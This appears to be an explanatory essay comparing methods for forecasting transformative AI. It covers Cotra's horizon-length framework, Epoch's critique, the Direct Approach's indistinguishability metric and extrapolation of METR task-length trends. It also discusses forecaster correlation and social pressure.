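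One objection at the time was that progress on short tasks couldn't settle whether transformative AI requires training on long horizons. People who think it does also expect steady gains on short language tasks, followed by a long wait before models can plan over months.

### Long projects made of shorter tasks

In March 2026, Cotra went further and doubted that many tasks are inherently long. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split up, because each action depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to split up, and projects that take several years of work almost always have milestones. She suspected that most large software projects are really collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

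Cotra was writing about measured time horizon, but her argument about splitting up long projects also weakens the case for a long H. If the longest data points lasted 80 hours instead of a subjective year, her formula would give about 1/110 as much compute. To get that reduction, developers would have to divide the feedback as well as the work, and feedback on how well a managing agent divided the project may not arrive until the end. Cotra thought the extreme version, in which nobody needs to understand the whole project, probably wouldn't fully work. She guessed that splitting a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

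### Epoch's investigation

Epoch asked whether horizon length is useful for forecasting. In its version of the hypothesis, a task's training compute can be predicted from model size, the task's horizon length and an exponent that is the same for every task. The theoretical support for this was weak. Some results in statistical learning imply that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which means an exponent of 1, but other analyses disagree.

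Published experiments gave very different exponents for different kinds of data. Epoch did not take this as a refutation, because the measurements were noisy and some were probably wrong. For language, a more careful experiment had already revised an earlier estimate to 1. But if world-class teams had mismeasured the exponents, horizon length would be hard to measure too.

Estimates of the horizon multiplier depend on the scaling exponent. Suppose data requirements grow with parameter count with an exponent of 0.8 for one task and 1 for another. The ratio of the second task's data requirement to the first's would be about five times as large at the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters of Cotra's brain-sized model as at 10¹¹ parameters. A researcher who assumed a common exponent would therefore get a different horizon multiplier at every model size.

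Developers can also avoid most long-horizon training by using curricula and transfer from easier tasks, so applying the hypothesis directly gives estimates that are too high. Epoch tentatively concluded that the hypothesis can't be used in practice to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, though it might still offer qualitative insight.

It also proposed splitting training into phases, giving each its own horizon and estimating each phase's compute separately. Pretraining would have a horizon of one token, and training on human feedback a longer one. This approach was untested, but it suggested experiments that would train models on one task with several methods, or with combinations of rewards that have different horizons. But a forecaster would need to know how many data points the later phases require once the earlier ones are complete. If every phase needed as many as Cotra's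 formula gives for a full training run, splitting the run would not reduce the compute estimate.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, was the commenter who worked out how far an uncertain exponent could move the data requirement. He went on to suggest that long tasks might need fewer data points, especially with imitation followed by fine-tuning, and called this a big part of why his timelines were much shorter than Cotra's. The author advised keeping a broad distribution over short, medium and long horizons, perhaps leaning towards short, because pretraining and expert iteration had already turned long problems into short ones. Trying to do better than that seemed too hard to be worth the effort.

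### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, dropped both the comparison with the brain and H. Their method, the Direct Approach, uses k, the amount of a model's output an expert judge must read to tell it from a human expert's. For example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognize a chess model, and most games are shorter than that, the model probably plays at about grandmaster level.

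The calculation starts from D, the gap between the model's loss per token and the lowest loss possible. D is also the average amount by which each token shifts an ideal judge's log-odds towards the right answer. A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence has to move by ln 9, or about 2.2. One verdict in ten will be wrong, so the average net movement is 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76, and

k ≈ 1.76 × s / D,

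where s is the factor by which a human judge is slower than an ideal one. For Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, the published scaling law gives a D of about 0.25. An ideal judge would need about seven tokens to recognize it, and a judge 50 times slower about 350.

The forecaster then picks the k that a transformative task requires and uses the scaling law to find the compute. Like H, k relates the length of a task to the training compute it requires, but compute rises far faster with k. In Cotra's formula, a horizon ten times as long requires ten times the compute. With the published exponents, D falls only as about the 0.15 power of compute, so a k ten times as large requires about three million times the compute. The model still gets feedback on every token, and it can stay convincing for longer only by predicting each token slightly more accurately.

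Choosing k is therefore riskier than choosing H. Barnett and Besiroglu averaged their Epoch colleagues' guesses for k, giving a 15th percentile of 3,129 tokens and an 85th of 141,714. Across this 45-fold range, the compute varies by nearly 11 orders of magnitude. They consider k an even larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law, but hope that experiments on simpler tasks such as chess could narrow it.

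The post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* suggests using the length of a scientific paper, 3,000 to 10,000 words, as the horizon length for research. A paper that long takes 15 to 50 minutes to read, although the research behind it may take years. The method leaves out those years because the model imitates finished papers. A commenter objected that important new papers differ from all earlier ones, so the calculation may only measure how coherently a model can rehash what people already know.

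The result is also an upper bound, and Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, thought the paper should have made this more obvious. A model that nobody can distinguish from an expert must be competent, but a model can be competent without passing that test, as Go programs are. The bound can be very loose. The post's central estimate was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP, while Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, calculated that a model writing human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP.

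The growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete suggests that the bound is loose. If effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.6, k, the length of text over which a model is indistinguishable from a person, would have risen about eightfold. METR's long-run trend implies that the measured time horizon rose 1,600-fold over the same period. k and time horizon measure different things, but agents evidently learned to do long tasks without first becoming indistinguishable from people over long texts.

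Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the method with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. It therefore changes Cotra's compute requirement but keeps the rest of her framework. A commenter on the original post entered 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP into a related model by Tom Davidson, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, and got dates from 2029 to 2044. With higher returns to software research, the range narrowed to 2027–2033. In that case, a compute difference of five orders of magnitude, nearly the gap between Cotra's short and long horizons, moved the date by only six years.

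### Extrapolating task length

The AI Futures Project instead asked how long a task an agent must be able to complete before it matches the best human coders, and when METR's trend would reach that length. Nobody knows the required length, so the project asked forecasters and experts to guess. One expert's central guess was six weeks, with an 80% interval from 16 to 4,000 hours. Another forecaster's interval went up to 1,200 years, because METR's tasks might be so unlike real work that a measured horizon of centuries would correspond to a few months in practice.

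These ranges matter less than they would in Cotra's formula. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, the median doubling time was about 4.5 months, so going from 16 hours to 4,000 hours takes eight doublings, or three years. A horizon of 1,200 working years is about 14 doublings beyond one working month, which adds a little over five years. The forecasters also gave a 40% to 45% probability to growth faster than exponential, since longer tasks may need few new skills.

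| Forecast | What the length describes | Effect of making it ten times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Experience in one data point | 10 times the compute |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Text a judge needs to recognize the model | About 3 million times the compute |
| AI 2027 | Task an agent must be able to complete | About 15 months' delay at a constant doubling time |

Forecasters who extrapolate test results don't need to know why long tasks are hard to learn, but their forecasts depend on which test they use. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project gave METR's switch to a new set of tasks as one reason. According to the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), its original model used time horizons to set the effective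 compute required for this milestone, so task length again determined a compute requirement. The update also looked at revenue and at uplift, which is how much AI speeds up people's work.

### Whether horizon length caused the forecast's error

In a 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributes Cotra's late date to her estimate of algorithmic progress rather than to horizon length. She estimated about 30% a year, whereas later data showed 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, and had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Putting the newer growth figures into Davidson's model moves its median from 2043 to 2030 without any change to H.

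Alexander thinks the horizons were wrong. In his view, METR's results rule out the estimate based on seconds, and years are unlikely because most projects take less time or can be split up. He adopts the AI Futures Project's figure of weeks to months, which would put all three estimates off by at least a factor of ten, but he argues that the errors mostly cancel.

The argument against an effective horizon length (H) of seconds confuses H with measured time horizon, which is the length of tasks an agent can complete. An agent that does hour-long tasks may have learned mostly from feedback on single tokens. Testing the short-horizon estimate would require training a model with the equivalent of about 10³¹ FLOP using 2020 algorithms and seeing whether it was transformative. If algorithmic progress triples training efficiency each year for six years, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about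 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, less than a hundredth of the compute needed.

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the "error" in an older forecast is only its difference from newer forecasts. Some apparent algorithmic progress could also reflect shorter horizons, because a technique that speeds up feedback reduces the compute needed for a given ability.

### How independent the forecasters are

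The forecasters did not move towards shorter horizons independently, which makes the shift weaker evidence. Cotra credited Kokotajlo, among others, with helping to change her mind about short horizons in 2022. Kokotajlo then discussed the subject with Epoch's author and went on to lead the AI Futures Project. The project took some of its estimates from a researcher at METR, where Cotra now works, and Alexander helped to write its AI 2027 scenario.

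If the errors of n equally good forecasters have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. If ρ is 0.8, five forecasters are as informative as about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that above 1.25. The true correlation is unknown, but these forecasters share most of their evidence as well as their contacts.

Cotra acknowledged social pressure to shorten her timelines. Most of her friends and colleagues already believed in short timelines, and in two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long and almost never that they were too short. She also saw an incentive not to revise them much, since a large revision would make her earlier views look less reasonable.

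Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revises an earlier expectation that measured time horizons would be about four times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. It now estimates a ratio closer to 20 and describes well over 100 as plausible. Ease of checking therefore matters more than previously thought, as one would expect if quick feedback reduces the data needed for training. But an agent can also use the checks to correct its work during a task, which would lengthen its time horizon even if training required just as much data.
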